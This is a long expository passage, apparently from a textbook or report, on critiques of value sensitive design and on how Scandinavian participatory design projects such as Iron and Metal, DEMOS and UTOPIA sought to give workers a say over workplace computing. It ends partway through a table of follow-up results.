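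A low threshold protects small groups, including powerful ones. Suppose 20 managers strongly object to the free-or-busy display because they want to see what their staff are doing. As 10% of the 200 employees, they can block a feature that 65% want, and the calendar stays as it was, with every appointment visible. If 20 other employees strongly object to that arrangement too, both options are dams and the designers have nothing left to choose.

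Many people would want to respect the technicians' objection and overrule the managers'. The procedure gives no grounds for this because it takes into account how many people object and how strongly, but not why.

### Which values ought to count?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised this problem for value sensitive design as a whole in 2011. As Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) explain in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, she argued that the approach leaves the idea of a value so open that it lacks a moral justification. Designers take their understanding of a value from whichever people they study. She wanted them to use an ethical theory as a moral baseline independent of both the stakeholders and themselves.

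The founders accept the logic behind this objection. In their 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues state that "is" does not imply "ought", so an interview can show that managers value oversight of their staff but not that they ought to have it. They could reply that they ask designers to concentrate on moral values, which moral philosophy helps to identify. The draft names three families of moral theory: deontology, which concerns duties and rights; consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; and virtue ethics, which concerns character.

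But these theories can disagree in the cases where designers need help. A deontologist might say the technicians have a right not to be tracked by their employer. A consequentialist might accept the tracking if it saved everyone else enough time. A designer free to use either theory can choose the one that supports the feature she already prefers.

Another reply is that designers can justify their choices project by project. The 2017 survey says they should state which values a project supports and justify which groups it includes and leaves out. UrbanSim's designers stated their commitments openly, but stated reasons can still be poor. Friedman and colleagues accept that a project's values may come from a principled analysis negotiated in public, but also that they may be tied to its funding source. A funder's wishes explain why designers support a value, but don't show that the designers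 are right to support it.

### Lists of values and the values people live by

In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected to starting from a ready-made list of values, such as the twelve listed by the founders of value sensitive design. They argued that a list gives extra weight to the values on it, according to *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021). Designers who start with a list may miss the values people actually live by. Le Dantec and his colleagues wanted designers to discover those values first, in people's daily lives.

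The founders' own advice on interviews shows how this can happen. In the 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues recommend defining a value, with formal criteria if possible, before asking people about it, because people cannot reflect directly on many of the concepts they use. They imagine an older person whose family can check on her through a home video system. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who. When asked why, she says that she might have a new friend and that it's none of their business.

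Friedman and colleagues interpret this answer as being about privacy. The woman herself might say that she wants her children to treat her as an adult. A team designing for privacy might blur the visitors' faces, while a team designing for her independence might ask whether the camera should be there at all.

The founders had always called their list of values incomplete. In 2017 Friedman and colleagues also acknowledged that designers could misuse such a list to favour its values over others that are just as important. They still find lists useful for getting designers started and for helping them justify discussing values in companies where nobody normally does. They recommend using interviews and observation alongside a list. For example, Lisa Nathan studied two ecovillages over time and found that email sometimes conflicted with the residents' wish for equal access to information, since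 some of them had little money or technical skill.

Researchers can also use fieldwork to correct the list. After studying older people in Australia, Oliver Burmeister and two colleagues proposed adding freedom as a core value. The founders could cite this as evidence that researchers can revise a list, and Le Dantec and his colleagues could reply that the list had lacked something as basic as freedom. Someone also had to decide that freedom differed enough from autonomy, which was already on the list, to need its own entry.

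Le Dantec's criticism is in tension with Manders-Huits's. She wanted designers to have a moral standard that does not depend on the stakeholders, whereas he and his colleagues wanted designers to bring fewer ready-made standards. Their approach should give designers a more accurate picture of what people care about. But a fuller picture will often contain more conflicts, and their approach gives designers less help in resolving them.

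### Universal values and the researcher's voice

In 2012 Borning, who had helped to found value sensitive design, and Michael Muller, who had long worked on participatory design, argued that value sensitive designers sometimes claimed too much and that this kept others from taking up the approach.

In one of these claims, the founders held that people everywhere share certain values but express them differently. Inuit families in an igloo, for instance, have no separate rooms, but they have conventions that give them some privacy. Friedman and colleagues add that values look more universal when described abstractly than when described through particular acts. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a designer. Even if everyone values privacy in some form, a designer still has to decide whether to let a family watch a grandmother's living room.

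Another question is who has the authority to draw up a universal list of values. The opposite view, that values hold only within a group, gives an outsider little basis for objecting when the group treats some of its members badly. Friedman and colleagues treat the matter as unresolved and report that Borning and Muller saw problems with both positions.

Borning and Muller were also concerned about whose voice readers hear. A sentence such as "stakeholders valued privacy" leaves out who chose and asked the questions and who interpreted the answers. They proposed that researchers make more modest claims about universal values and explain the context in which each list of values arose. They also wanted publications to give more room to participants' voices and make clear who the researchers were.

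The founders adopted the last proposal. In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to disclose their background, and quote one such disclosure from a project on interviews about the Rwanda Tribunal, the international court for the 1994 genocide. It lists the project's North American members as designers, technologists, videographers and specialists in law and human rights. The Rwandan members were counsellors and interpreters with experience of healing after conflict, and the local partner was a Quaker-based organisation. Readers can see from this that most of the technical expertise came from North America, but not how often the Rwandan members persuaded the others to change the design.

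Borning and Muller propose ways to make disagreements easier to see, but do not claim to settle them. A team that followed their proposals in the calendar case would publish its thresholds, describe whom it surveyed, print the technicians' objections in their own words and disclose that the managers had paid for the work. The technicians would then have good evidence for a complaint, but the team would still have to decide whether to build the location display.

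### Should designers commit to an ethical theory?

Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argue that value sensitive designers need to commit to an ethical theory in order to distinguish moral values from mere preferences. They favour a mid-level theory, which is more specific than a general principle such as "maximise happiness" but applies to more than a single case.

Jacobs gave another reason in a part of the 2021 agenda that she wrote with Christiane Grünloh and Ibo van de Poel, who proposed the value hierarchy. A theory could make decisions about conflicting values more systematic and transparent, and keep designers from relying too much on their own preferences or those of the most powerful group. This is a good argument, because a theory gives weaker parties something to appeal to. If the company has publicly committed to protecting workers from surveillance, the technicians can hold it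 to that even though there are only 16 of them.

But the same part of the agenda includes a warning that some conflicts have no solution. Liberty and equality may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them against each other. A theory that puts liberty first would produce a decision, but people who care more about equality would have no reason to accept it. Friedman and colleagues also ask who should bring ethical expertise into a project and when, but they don't give an answer.

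In their part of the agenda, Huldtgren and her co-authors ask whether ethical analysis should begin before design work. Their examples are secure killing machines and robots that care for elderly people. A team might carefully design either of these around its stakeholders' values without asking whether anyone should build it.

The founders have taken the critics seriously. Manders-Huits, Jacobs and Huldtgren all attended the 2016 workshop that produced the agenda, and Friedman is the first author of the paper that raises the question of whether value sensitive design should commit to a particular ethical framework. One practical reason to leave the choice open is that team members who disagree about moral theory can often still agree that a feature is right. The cookie project, for example, needed a definition of informed consent but not a theory of justice.

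### Capability sensitive design

In 2020 Jacobs proposed capability sensitive design, a version of value sensitive design with an ethical theory built in. A capability is something a person has a real opportunity to do or be. The economist Amartya Sen developed the idea, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used it to list ten central capabilities that everyone ought to have for a dignified life. Her list includes life, bodily health and emotions.

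Jacobs uses the ten capabilities as the moral standard for technologies that concern health, well-being and social justice. Designers still carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. They write requirements using a value hierarchy with capabilities in place of values at the top. They also study conversion factors, the circumstances that allow a person to turn an opportunity into something she does. An exercise app, for example, will not help someone who has no safe place to walk, so its designer has to consider the user's circumstances as well as the app.

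The theory can settle some disputes. Nussbaum's list includes control over one's environment, which covers political participation and fair conditions at work. This gives the technicians' objection a moral basis that a manager's curiosity, however strong, lacks. But the managers might answer that tracking could save the life of a technician who has an accident alone, and life is on the list too. The list doesn't rank these two serious claims, so designers can use the theory to dismiss the appeal to curiosity but not to choose between control and safety.

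Maocheia-Ricci and Law report that few people have put capability sensitive design into practice. One group used it to study how to turn farm waste into products such as biofuels in a socially just way. Maocheia-Ricci, Law and colleagues developed a step-by-step workflow for applying the method that also considers how capabilities affect one another. A corrosive disadvantage is one that leads to others, as when someone who can no longer travel also loses contact with friends. A fertile functioning brings further benefits. Designers can use this distinction to decide what to protect first, which partly makes up for the lack of a ranking.

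Le Dantec's criticism applies to Nussbaum's list as much as to the founders'. Her list is open-ended, and Maocheia-Ricci and Law's workflow begins by rewording it for the community concerned, but the designers still start with her ten headings. Nussbaum has at least argued at length for her list, but a community that rejects her arguments may not see why a philosopher's list should take precedence over its own.

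### A method for any philosophy

In March 2026 Maocheia-Ricci and Law proposed that designers build a method from whichever political philosophy suits a project. They call the general form "-sensitive design", and the name of the philosophy goes before the hyphen. Designers choose a community and find a philosophy that fits it. They reword the philosophy's principles for that community and discuss them with the people affected to find priorities and gaps. They then write requirements with a value hierarchy, test prototypes and repeat the process where necessary.

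Their example is dependency-sensitive design. The philosopher John Rawls listed five primary goods as a basis for equality in society. Eva Kittay objected that his list overlooked people who depend on others for care, and the people who look after them, so she added a sixth. Maocheia-Ricci and Law turn the six goods into shorter values for designers:

| Primary good | Value for designers |
|---|---|
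| Freedom of thought and conscience | Agency in thought |
| Freedom of movement | Agency in movement and travel |
| Powers or offices that give individuals a degree of governance | Agency in self-governance |
| Income and wealth | Ability to meet ends |
| Social bases of self-respect | Respect from social institutions |
| Care for dependants and support for those who look after them (Kittay's addition) | Care for dependants and caregivers |

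Even this simplification involves moral choices. Rawls was concerned with how society divides income and wealth, so a disabled person with just enough to live on might still have a complaint if others had far more. Under "ability to meet ends", the same person might have no complaint. A design team could make this change while simplifying the wording, without noticing that it had weakened the theory.

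Maocheia-Ricci and Law present dependency-sensitive design as a hypothetical example and have not yet tested it. It is most likely to help a team that works with one community whose members accept the philosophy behind it. They suggest it would suit older adults or people with physical disabilities better than newcomers or refugees. But some refugees are older adults, and a system for a care home also affects low-paid staff and the residents' families, whose interests may differ.

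The method would be of little use in the kind of dispute UrbanSim was built for. Maocheia-Ricci and Law also propose an ecology-sensitive design, which draws on the social theorist Murray Bookchin. Environmental campaigners could use it to argue for a growth boundary, while landowners could build a rival method from a philosophy of property rights. Both groups could follow every step correctly and reach opposite requirements. The framework has no rule for choosing between them, or for excluding an ideology that denies some people equal standing.

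People then disagree about which theory to use rather than which features to build. This may further disadvantage the less powerful, because a field technician can easily explain why she doesn't want her employer to track her, but may find it hard to say whether the company should prefer Rawls to Nussbaum.

Someone also needs the authority to choose. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that value sensitive design has not directly addressed power, and that many projects assumed company policy or the law would support doing the right thing. In a planning dispute, voters can remove the officials who decide on a growth boundary. In most companies, managers decide whether to install the calendar, and they can ignore both the survey and the theory unless employees can hold them to the result.

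## How did participatory design give workers a say over computers?

Scandinavian unions tried two ways of winning employees a say over computers at work. In the 1970s, researchers helped local union members study the systems their employers were introducing and bargain over them, and the unions won written rights to information and consultation. In the 1980s, unions and researchers set out to design a better system for newspaper typographers. The system never became a finished commercial product, but software designers in many countries took up the project's methods, usually without the bargaining rights.

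### The Iron and Metal project

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest in the country, began a research project in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project in Norway that a union carried out without the employers. Kristen Nygaard, who led the work, had helped create Simula, the first object-oriented programming language.

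The original plan was conventional. Two researchers and two union staff members would examine two or three computer-based planning and control systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands. The union's workplace branches, called local clubs, would comment on the work at four sites.

The union members could not apply the project's findings in their factories. Ehn explains that the project had copied the kind of study managers order from consultants. Managers can use such a study because they know what they want and have discussed for decades how to put the results into practice. The union had no settled goals for computers or production planning, so a metalworker could read an accurate account of a planning system and still not know what to ask of his employer.

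The researchers therefore reversed the roles, so that the clubs chose problems that mattered at their own workplace and the researchers assisted them. Union members formed investigation groups, which met for two or three hours at least twice a week. Between meetings they drafted proposals, talked to colleagues and took courses. They always started from a problem that every worker knew, and studied as much of the technology as they needed to solve it.

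One group evaluated its company's computer systems, including a production information system still under development. Others proposed changes to a main assembly line, reviewed how workers had taken part in planning a new plant, and drafted a policy programme for their club. The project also produced textbooks and training programmes on technology so members elsewhere could learn from its work.

In *User Participation*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) attribute the project's success to combining local action with a national strategy. The clubs found out what workers needed to know about a computer system, and the national organisations could then negotiate a right to that information for everyone.

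A Danish project called DUE, which ran from 1977 to 1980, focused more on teaching. *Creating conditions for participation* (Bødker, 1994) reports that it led to a one-week course, which up to 500 union members a year attended for about 13 years. Participants spent much of the week in groups, working out what their union could do at their own workplace.

### What a data agreement gave workers

A Norwegian union club and its employer signed the first data agreement at the beginning of 1974. In April 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a central agreement, and many local ones followed. Workers could now elect data shop stewards, union representatives who specialised in computer systems. The *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), the general contract between the union federation (LO) and the employers' confederation (N.A.F.), provides for these stewards in addition to the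 ordinary ones.

The 1975 agreement obliged managers to inform the stewards early, and "in a language that can be understood by nonspecialists". The stewards could also see all documentation on the hardware and software it covered. LO and N.A.F. (1982) used very similar wording in a later general agreement on technology, which sets out the rights in more detail:

- **Information:** The company tells the stewards about planned systems, and about related research projects, before it carries out its decisions.
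- **Documents:** The workers' special representative can see all documents about equipment and programs. Employees who take part in a particular project can see the documents they need for it.
- **Time and training:** The company allows enough time for the work, makes up lost earnings and trains the representatives. The training can include courses that prepare them to take an active part in systems design.
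- **Expert help:** Stewards can make reasonable use of the company's own experts. With the management's consent they can also consult outside experts, normally at the company's expense.
- **Limits on use:** The company defines what a computer system is for, and has to discuss any other use with the stewards first.
- **Personal data:** The company and the stewards together prepare instructions for storing and using data about employees.

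Under these terms, a company that introduced a shared calendar for arranging meetings would have to talk to the stewards before using it to count each employee's meeting hours. An outsider could check whether that discussion took place and whether the stewards received the documents, so parts of a data agreement are as testable as a good software requirement.

The agreement gave workers no general veto, however. The stewards had a right to speak before managers carried out a decision, but managers may already have made it by then. A manager could hear the objections to counting meeting hours, disagree and go ahead. The clause on outside experts is also weaker than it looks, because the stewards needed management's consent to bring one in and were most likely to want one when they distrusted management.

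### The repair shop in Örebro

The DEMOS project began in Sweden in 1975 with support from the national trade union confederation. Its researchers came from computer science, sociology, economics and engineering, and worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro.

The State Railways had told the repair workers' union in 1974 that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Project groups interviewed the workers and divided each of their jobs into small steps, which they combined with a database of standard times from several large companies. The computer then generated instructions such as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. The union had recently got rid of piecework, and the new system could time its members' work down to these small steps.

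Workers were already formally participating, because each of management's project groups included a union representative. After two years the union was still dissatisfied with its influence, and in March 1976 it set up its own investigation group of 14 people. It asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. As they talked, the union and the researchers agreed that the timings were less important than the fact that the system could take the skill out of the work, so they decided to investigate production planning as a whole.

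The investigation group found that people lost a lot of time looking for tools and spare parts, that engines passed through the shop at an uneven rate, and that draughts and bad working positions were harming people's health. The union wanted managers to solve the planning problems before anyone discussed measuring time by computer. But in the project groups, the managers and their consultants kept to technical questions and went on developing ISA-KLAR. Ehn calls the union's chances of influencing the design there "more or less illusory".

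The union then demanded that work on the system stop until the two sides agreed on its design and use, and its national organisation backed the demand. Management officially accepted and appointed two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. In practice the repair workers did the design, and a technical specialist reviewed their proposals and made only minor changes. They proposed that everyone should learn every stage of a repair and that the teams should plan their own work.

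In May 1978 the union added demands about later design projects. It wanted to approve the design methods and run its own parallel investigation, with the cost counted as part of the company's investment.

Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, gave workers limited help. It required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, and gave unions access to the documents management referred to in negotiations. If the two sides failed to agree, the employer still decided.

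The repair workers had no more legal power in the planning groups than their representatives had in the project groups, but they had a year's investigation to draw on, the support of a national union and a proposal of their own. Ehn concludes that the most important condition for a union's participation in design is building up its own knowledge in a separate process.

### Why bargaining seemed too weak

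By 1980 the researchers thought local bargaining had limits. A union could influence training, the organisation of work and how a company introduced a system, but the vendor had already decided what the system could do. According to the research programme for the next project, quoted in *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), existing production technology was often an "insurmountable barrier" to union demands for meaningful work. If every page make-up system on the market hides the page from the person laying it out, for example, even a union with excellent consultation rights can only help choose among bad systems.

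Computers were replacing graphic workers' older methods of typesetting and layout, and in Britain and the United States the whole trade seemed in danger of disappearing. Unions there mostly resisted the new technology, but the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted technology that would use its members' skills.

Lundin describes the thinking behind this as a "soft" technological determinism. The researchers believed that technology largely shapes working conditions, but that people could choose which technology to develop. They gave a system's features more weight than Friedman and colleagues do, who argue that actual use also depends on what people are trying to achieve. For example, a manager could still have bought an excellent page make-up tool and assigned an untrained, lower-paid person to use it.

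### UTOPIA

The new project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to about 1985. Its name is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality of work perspective. The union worked with the Swedish Center for Working Life, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University in Denmark. About fifteen people took part, including five union members.

The UTOPIA project had unusually friendly partners. A tax on employers' wage bills financed the Center for Working Life. The Swedish state owned Liber, the computer supplier. Of the two newspapers involved, *Aftonbladet* was Social Democratic and the Danish paper *Information* belonged to its own staff. Lundin thinks the project would probably not have happened without support from government agencies.

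At first the researchers used standard methods. They interviewed the typographers, drew diagrams of how information moved through the newspaper and wrote descriptions of the system. The typographers found the diagrams and descriptions too abstract to work with. Their own explanations were also incomplete. A typographer could say that he picked up the text with a knife, placed it at the bottom of the page and adjusted it to a line, but the researchers learned little from this about how to handle the knife or recognise a good layout.

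The work improved when the two groups stopped relying on descriptions and began visiting newspapers, trade shows, vendors and research laboratories together. They set up a technology laboratory in Stockholm, where the typographers could make up pages using mock-ups of equipment that did not yet exist. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list wooden mice, cardboard laser printers, paper menus, and colour slides that showed a task such as cropping a picture step by step in *Co-operative Design*. The laboratory also had a graphic workstation for prototypes closer to working software.

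The researchers called this "design by doing." A typographer sat at the mock-up and laid out a page. He could say that the screen should be bigger because he needed to see two facing pages at once, or that he got a well-balanced page with one version of the design but not with another. He could also show what he meant by cropping a picture as he explained.

Participants used a box of waxed cards to model the organisation of work. A new page make-up system would affect who did which job, and the designers had to decide, for instance, whether to support the traditional composing room or closer cooperation between typographers and journalists. The cards let people try out a division of work before anyone bought the equipment for it.

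### Why cardboard works

Ehn argues that skilled people can't give a complete description of what they need, though many design methods assume that users can. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can say it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds may recognise it immediately and still struggle to put it into words. Much of a typographer's skill is like knowing the sound of a clarinet. He can lay out a balanced page and notice when a tool prevents it, but he cannot write a specification for one.

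A mock-up can therefore be crude, provided it resembles something people know how to use. In 1982 the researchers wrote "desktop laser printer" on an empty cardboard box. The typographers had never heard of such printers, which existed only in advanced research laboratories. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could work out what they would do if they had one again. The researchers came up with the printer because they knew what would soon be technically possible, while the typographers knew how it would be useful in their work.

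Mock-ups also let designers explain technical limits. Very large, sharp displays were extremely expensive at the time, and the researchers could build that limit into the simulation so that the typographers experienced its effects. Because a mock-up took only cardboard and an afternoon to make, they could discard a bad design without losing months of programming.

This method leaves many questions unanswered. A cardboard printer never jams and has no particular speed, so the typographers could not find out whether a real one would meet a newspaper deadline. Ehn also accepts that starting from traditional skills may hinder revolutionary designs, though he thinks such designs are rare.

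He admits that most users found design work boring and some stopped taking part. He cites the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who held that participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants, the results are likely to be implemented, and it is fun. Designers can make a workshop more enjoyable with games and role play, but they usually need somebody else's money and authority to implement the results.

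### What happened to TIPS

The laboratory work led to a written specification for a system that newspapers could use to prepare text and images for printing. Liber was already developing such a system, the Text and Image Processing System (TIPS), and based its pilot version mainly on the specification. The project published requirement specifications in 1983, and according to Lundin, unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations as guidelines for what workers should demand of new technology. The specifications could therefore also help typographers whose employers had no interest in TIPS.

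Accounts differ on what became of TIPS. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, write that UTOPIA produced a working system, which several newspapers tested and an image-processing company eventually acquired. Bjerknes and Bratteteig agree that newspapers tested it, but add that it was "never taken into use". Bødker and colleagues describe a pilot installation of the image system in real production at *Aftonbladet*. Ehn, who led the project, explains that the vendor ran short of capital before it had developed a product for the market, and had to sell the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing.

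The accounts mostly agree once the trials are considered separately from the finished product. At least one newspaper used the image system in production, so "never taken into use" is too strong for the pilot, though it seems right for the finished system the project had hoped for. Kuhn and Winograd don't mention the vendor's lack of money, which makes a forced sale look like an ordinary commercial success. Page make-up, the task for which the typographers had tried so many mock-ups, probably suffered most from the sale. None of these writers reports how typographers fared with TIPS in long-term daily work, so there is little evidence on whether the design would have protected their skills.

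Ehn blames the limited money and technical expertise of small countries rather than the design approach. The vendor's troubles support him, and nobody has shown that the typographers' requirements were at fault. But the unions had turned to design because they wanted an alternative to the systems on the market, and that required someone to pay for the product as well as the prototype.

### Who was missing from the laboratory

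UTOPIA designed for one occupation in a workplace that had several. Journalists also had a stake in how pages were put together, and managers decided what to buy. Bødker, who took part in the project, writes that it showed the potential and the problems of working with a single group in such a setting. Ehn feared that lack of cooperation between the unions might do more to undermine the project's aims than the newspaper owners or the vendors.

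Bjerknes and Bratteteig are harsher, and point to the perforator typists, women who retyped on computers what journalists had written on typewriters. The typists would have nothing to type once journalists had their own computers. The researchers Gunnarson and Lodin argued in one of UTOPIA's own reports that the typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of this proposal in the work agreements the project approved. In their view, UTOPIA supported the graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men.

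This is a serious objection to a project that aimed at democracy, since the skilled workers could gain collective agency while the typists lost their jobs. The project had studied the typists' situation, but they had no comparable part in the design.

With no managers present, the typographers could speak freely in the laboratory, but an employer still had to buy the system and organise the work around it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig observe that introducing technology against management's will seems very difficult, and that every project inside an organisation needed some cooperation from managers, even when the researchers openly sided with the workers. Ehn concedes that ordinary companies did not give workers, union staff and scientists the time and money to design tools together over several years.

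### How the methods spread

Bødker and colleagues now regard the experience and methods, more than the tool at *Aftonbladet*, as UTOPIA's main results. Software designers outside Scandinavia adopted paper prototypes, which users try out before anyone writes the program, and scenarios in which people act out a future working day. They also began holding workshops with users early in a project. In 1996, Kuhn and Winograd reported that some of these ideas were becoming standard practice in the computing industry. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that most developers at least said they supported involving users early, but often lacked the time or insight to do it.

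Some of the original researchers later changed their approach. In one project, Bødker and her colleagues worked with both managers and staff at the Aarhus branch of the Danish labour inspectorate. The managers agreed to stay away from a half-day workshop on what needed to improve, because staff are reluctant to criticise in front of them. Ten inspectors, secretaries and managers then tried out mock-ups and played an organisational game together at a three-day seminar.

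When the branch introduced personal computers, the inspectors began to write their own letters, and most of the secretaries worried about losing their jobs. Bødker writes that this conflict came out mainly as individual frustration rather than collective action. She and her colleagues later admitted that everyone can easily be taken in by a friendly atmosphere until the real issues of power appear.

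In ordinary projects, according to Bødker, the users chosen to participate often lack backing from their colleagues, training, and relief from their normal work. Often they cannot even call a meeting with their colleagues during working hours. Management makes the final decision and can then present the system as what "the users" wanted, which makes it harder for those who took part to object.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe the change as a shift from politics to ethics. The early projects tried to secure democracy through laws, agreements and unions. From the mid-1980s, democracy depended increasingly on the conscience of the individual developer, who often had no professional organisation to turn to in a conflict with an employer.

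At a conference in 1994, Tom Erickson of Apple proposed four measures of participation: how directly users deal with the designers, how long they are involved, how much of the system they can discuss, and how much control they have over decisions. Kuhn and Winograd place the original Scandinavian projects high on all four.

Suppose a company invites six employees to try out a paper version of the shared office calendar. They talk directly to the designers, so the session does well on Erickson's first measure. But it lasts only a few hours, covers only the screens and leaves every decision to the company. The employees may persuade the designers to improve the colours and menus. If they object to the weekly count of their meeting hours, the designers can pass the objection on, but without something like a data agreement the managers don't have to discuss it.

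## Did the workplace projects shift power, and did their results last?

Twenty years after the Iron and Metal project, researchers disagreed about how much power the union projects had won for workers. In 1992 the American sociologist Philip Kraft and the Danish computer scientist Jørgen Bansler argued that the collective resource approach had changed little in ordinary Scandinavian workplaces. Morten Kyng, who had helped develop the approach, disputed this. In the same year, a review of ten participatory projects found that software often stayed in use after the researchers left, but participation usually stopped.

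### The case against the collective resource approach

Scandinavian researchers began visiting American universities and union halls in the late 1970s, and their accounts convinced many Americans that Scandinavian workers helped design the machines they used. In *The Collective Resource Approach*, Kraft and Bansler (1992) asked what had changed in practice.

They thought the reasoning behind the strategy was sensible. Scandinavian employers competed in international markets and had to keep improving their technology, and they needed well-organised workers to cooperate. If workers took the lead in developing new technology, employers would depend on them even more, and the unions could ask for a larger say in return.

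The installation of the UTOPIA project's first system at the newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested this reasoning. Under an agreement with the supplier, the project's members were to help install the system, define how people would work with it and recommend training. The newspaper's managers refused to cooperate, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. *Aftonbladet* bought the technology, but the project had to abandon its plan for organising the work, a failure that the supplier's lack of money cannot explain. The managers could have the new tools without the new division of work, so contributing to the design gave the typographers little bargaining power.

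Most of Kraft and Bansler's other evidence came from Danish researchers. J. Stranddorf, who reviewed the Scandinavian literature and added case studies of his own, concluded in 1989 that the strategy had so far had little success. Clausen and Langaa Jensen listed the problems they saw:

- Local unions seldom had enough time or knowledge.
- Union officials gave technology a low priority and found it hard to combine with their usual activities.
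- Often only one or two enthusiasts in a union promoted the approach, and this had little effect in the long run.
- Workers' representatives joined in too late, when managers had already made the important decisions, and it was hard to find a clear point at which to negotiate.
- Many unions cared more about recruiting members from other unions when new technology arrived than about influencing how the company would use it.
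- Large parts of the union movement feared that working with these researchers would undermine their long-standing cooperation with employers.

Stronger legal rights might have brought the representatives in earlier, but would not have changed the minds of officials who thought technology unimportant. In four Danish case studies, Clausen and Lorentzen found that local unions mostly tried to stop or slow new technology. They concentrated on saving jobs, over which they had very little influence, and came to feel powerless.

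### What the agreements allowed

Kraft and Bansler traced much of this to the Scandinavian bargaining system. National federations of unions and employers negotiated agreements that set the pattern for almost the whole private sector, and nobody could strike while an agreement was in force. Unions and managers instead discussed new technology in joint committees, and either side could request outside mediation.

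The Danish agreement obliged employers to tell employees about planned changes and hear their responses. Employers could then introduce any technology that the law and the other agreements allowed. Through this system, the national unions had built close relations with employers, which gave them informal influence, so they had little reason to support local groups that challenged managers directly. The organised cooperation that made the union projects possible therefore also limited what the projects could achieve.

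Kraft and Bansler give good evidence that workers had no veto. Their evidence about how much workers used the rights they did have is weaker, because they do not count the agreements in force or the times stewards used them to change a company's plans. They also rely mainly on evidence from Denmark. They say the Scandinavian systems are alike in most essentials, but the Norwegian data agreements gave stewards access to technical documents, which is a stronger right than a chance to comment.

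Some of the Norwegian experience also suggests that inactive unions had not always given up. The Work Environment Act of 1977 gave all employees rights of participation, whether or not they belonged to a union. Kari Thoresen of the Norwegian Computing Centre observed that the local committees sometimes worked smoothly enough for unions to see no need to get involved. Her observation does not establish how often those committees changed a design.

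### Kyng's answer and the reply

Kyng answered Bansler and Kraft in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994), and they responded in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994). By their account, he objected that they had misrepresented the researchers and offered opinions without evidence, and that the approach had moved on since its early projects.

The complaint about evidence was the easiest to answer. Bansler and Kraft pointed to the Danish studies and to their own long-term research on how Danish companies introduced technology. Their argument was based on research, not only on opinion, though readers might find the studies too narrow.

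Kyng also maintained that the researchers had always understood the limits of their strategy. He quoted a 1987 passage in which he and Pelle Ehn acknowledged that a local union could not really compete with management's resources. Bansler and Kraft called this a ritual disclaimer, because Ehn and Kyng had introduced it by saying that the strategy had "proved workable and most useful". The strategy could have been useful despite this limit. The repair workers in Örebro got a great deal out of their own investigation, but they had a team of researchers to help them, which few local unions had. If the strategy worked only with that much help, Kraft and Bansler were right that it was unlikely to change ordinary workplaces.

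Bansler and Kraft admitted a mistake about funding. They had written that the national unions and employers' organisations paid for the early projects and cut the money when they realised they were subsidising a challenge to their own system. The money came from governments. But Bansler's 1985 interviews with the researchers showed how much union politics had mattered. Kyng himself told Bansler that a Danish government council was unwilling to fund the DUE project, but gave in after people from the union confederation told it unofficially that its membership would change if it refused.

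Ehn had described the opposite experience in Sweden, where the confederation changed its policy towards the end of the DEMOS project and began to criticise the researchers, so its support for UTOPIA was lukewarm. The correction removes the claim that the unions withdrew their own money, but a good deal of evidence still suggests that the projects needed allies among union leaders and could lose them.

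The two sides disagreed most about whether cooperation between designers and users makes a workplace more democratic. In a 1991 book, Joan Greenbaum and Kyng called such cooperation a first step. To them, democracy at work meant giving workers more choices and letting more voices be heard. Bansler and Kraft agreed that better tools for some workers were worth having, but thought they had little effect on who controls the pace of work, whether there will be any work, and who will get it.

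### Would the approach work in America?

When American designers were becoming interested in the Scandinavian methods, few American workers could bargain over technology. About 15% of American workers belonged to unions, compared with about 90% of private-sector workers in Scandinavia. Among American programmers and systems analysts in the private sector, less than 0.5% did.

In these conditions, Bansler and Kraft expected managers to be the methods' real customers, picking out the techniques that raised output and leaving the rest. American companies already used words such as "empowerment" and "teamwork", which in practice often meant that employees worked harder and supervised one another. Bansler and Kraft mention a Californian technology company whose managers shut down an internal electronic bulletin board after employees began using it to criticise personnel policies. European researchers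 who heard the story at a conference asked what the union and the works council had done, and the Americans' reply, "what unions? what works council?", suggested that the company had neither.

One company's story cannot show what would happen across the United States, but it illustrates how little a communication tool protects its users when their employer owns it. In the same year, Bødker was more hopeful. She thought designers could still learn from the union projects how to create the conditions for participation, even though circumstances in companies in the 1990s were very different.

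### Ten projects revisited

Conference papers usually described participatory projects while they were running or soon after they ended. In *Participatory Design Projects*, Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992) followed up on 25 published reports from the conferences of an international working group on computers and work. They sent a questionnaire to one author of each report to find out what had happened since. Fifteen replied, and the reviewers examined the ten projects with the most substantial reports. These projects, which included UTOPIA, took place in seven countries between the late 1970s and 1991.

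The researchers who replied said that users had become more confident with computers and more willing to take the initiative. Some projects had produced teaching material that unions used for years. Finn Kensing, who worked on the Danish DUE project, said his team had contributed to later technology agreements. The reviewers concluded that the projects had basically achieved their goals but had generally not led to participation that could continue on its own.

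| Project | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Record system for nurses, Norway | The pilot ran until the computer crashed the following year. The nurses wanted it back, but the vendor did not restore it. |
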